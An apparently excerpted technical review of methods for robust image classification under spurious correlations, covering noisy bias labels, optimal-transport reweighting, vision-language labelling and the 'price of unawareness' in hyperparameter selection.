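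### Wrong bias labels

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, work out what wrong bias labels do to group balancing. They assume two equally common classes and two off-diagonal groups, each with a share $\pi_0$ of the data. If a random share p of the bias labels is wrong, each off-diagonal group appears to have the share

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

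The first term represents the group's own samples that are labelled correctly. The second represents samples from the much larger on-diagonal group of the same class that are mislabelled as belonging to this group. If 5% of the data is off-diagonal, $\pi_0$ is 0.025. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, the two terms are equal, so half of the samples labelled off-diagonal are actually on-diagonal.

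Balancing the apparent groups leaves the real groups unbalanced. The table shows the share of total weight on real off-diagonal samples and the log-odds that the bias cue retains in Alavi's model.

| Wrong bias labels | Off-diagonal share after balancing | Log-odds of the bias cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 1% | 42% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 9% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.9 |

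At 50% noise, the labels are random and balancing achieves nothing. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model with unlimited data, rising label noise lowers the worst-group accuracy of up-weighting and discarding at the same rate, down to the level of ERM.

One proposed method ignores the bias labels during training. It first fits a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough to limit it to a few features, usually those for the bias cue. It then retrains the last layer, giving more weight to the samples this classifier gets wrong. On CelebA, this did better than group balancing once 10% of the gender labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, the two methods did equally well with 5% of the labels wrong, and group balancing did worse at 10%.

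On Waterbirds, wrong labels hardly mattered because the retraining data came from the balanced validation set, where $\pi_0$ is about 1/4 and the formula gives 1/4 for every p. The method still used a small set with correct bias labels to choose its settings, and Stromberg and colleagues call tuning without such a set an open question.

### Weights from a small reference set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of off-diagonal samples as a reference and gives more weight to training samples that resemble them. It measures resemblance with optimal transport, which compares two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other.

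Think of each training picture of a waterbird as a pile of sand and each reference picture of a waterbird as a hole of fixed size. Moving sand costs more the further apart the two pictures' features are. The solution gives every training sample a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if its pile were larger. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

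where τ controls how uneven they are. Jo and colleagues then rescale them so that each class has the same total.

Because the holes have a fixed size, a hundred similar pictures near one reference picture have to share the same hole and can't all get large weights. When Jo and colleagues used the distance to the nearest reference pictures instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 90.9% to 76.7%.

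The full reference set for Waterbirds has 599 pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with a quarter of them and 89.8% with about 60. But the method needs more than 60 bias labels, because Jo and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires bias labels to measure. Finding the off-diagonal pictures also takes labels. Half of the Waterbirds validation set is off-diagonal, so finding 60 takes about 120 labels. If only 5% were off-diagonal, it would take about 1,200.

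The weights still work well when some class labels are wrong. With 30% of the training labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.3%, compared with 52.2% for Group DRO and 2.7% for JTT. A landbird labelled "waterbird" tends to be far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. Worst-group accuracy was still 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in the reference set were flipped, which meant that about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were landbirds.

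### Labels from vision-language models

Models that connect pictures with text can supply bias labels without hand labelling. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses such a model's text representations to infer each picture's bias label, then trains only the text prompt. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), software proposes bias cues for questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. Annotators edit the proposals, and an image generator makes new test pictures from the edited proposals.

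Such labels can be accurate overall and still not be good enough for weighting. By Stromberg and colleagues' formula, even with 95% accurate labels, half of the pictures labelled as off-diagonal can be mislabelled. The errors may also concentrate in the rare groups, as they did with Nam and colleagues' network. That network wasn't a vision-language model, but *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* cites earlier findings that vision-language models also do poorly on some groups. For example, a model that associates ducks with water might label a car park as water when there is a duck in it.

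Human review of machine-proposed labels helps, but Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who see a proposed class tend to confirm it. The effect was clear for PASCAL VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent for KITTI, a dataset of street scenes.

A blind check of a random sample avoids this problem. Alavi audits machine-made edits this way to get an upper limit on their error rate, and the same approach works for labels. If a person checks 59 random pictures from those labelled off-diagonal and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all the pictures labelled off-diagonal is below 5% with 95% confidence. The sample has to come from this group because a sample of the whole dataset would contain very few off-diagonal pictures.

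### What the training data can't settle

Some information about the bias has to come from outside the training data. Alavi cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues showing that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable, meaning which feature's link to the label will persist when conditions change.

For example, suppose shape matches the label in 95% of the training pictures and colour in 90%, with independent errors. Later, one of these links reverses and the other stays stable. A procedure that uses only the training data must return the same classifier whichever link reverses. A classifier that follows shape will be right 95% of the time if the colour link reverses and 5% of the time if the shape link does. One that follows colour will be right 10% of the time if the colour link reverses and 90% of the time if the shape link does.

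Unlike the case where every sample lies on the diagonal, the training set here contains plenty of off-diagonal samples, but more data of the same kind still wouldn't show which cue to trust. Bias labels, a person's knowledge of the task, or labelled samples from the new conditions can settle the question. Methods without any of these, such as LfF and JTT, depend on an assumption.

### The price of unawareness

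Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, measure how much a method loses when developers choose its settings without bias labels. They call this the price of unawareness:

$$\mathrm{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma}\,\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}$$

WGA(γ) is the worst-group accuracy on test data with settings γ, and $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ are the settings with the best average accuracy on validation data. The ratio of the best achievable worst-group accuracy to WGA($\gamma_{\text{avg}}$) is 1 if the developer loses nothing by using $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$, and 2 if worst-group accuracy is half of what it could have been.

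With enough validation data from the same distribution as the test data, the price is simply the ratio between the results of choosing settings by worst-group accuracy and by average accuracy. The results in *Just Train Twice* for both ways of choosing therefore give rough values:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| LfF | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| JTT | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The true prices may be somewhat higher, because the best settings on the test data could beat those chosen on the validation data.

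A method that performs equally badly with all settings has a price of 1, so a low price doesn't mean that a method is good. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the average worst-group accuracy over all the settings tried. When computing the price, they leave out settings with a worst-group accuracy of zero, which could make the ratio infinite, so the price can understate the risk of complete failure.

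Their own method, TAB, avoids some of this burden by adding no settings of its own, though developers still have to choose ordinary ones such as the learning rate. It records each sample's loss throughout ordinary training and splits each class into two clusters by these loss histories. It then copies random samples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains again. TAB assumes that the smaller cluster holds the off-diagonal samples, but mislabelled samples can have unusual loss histories too.
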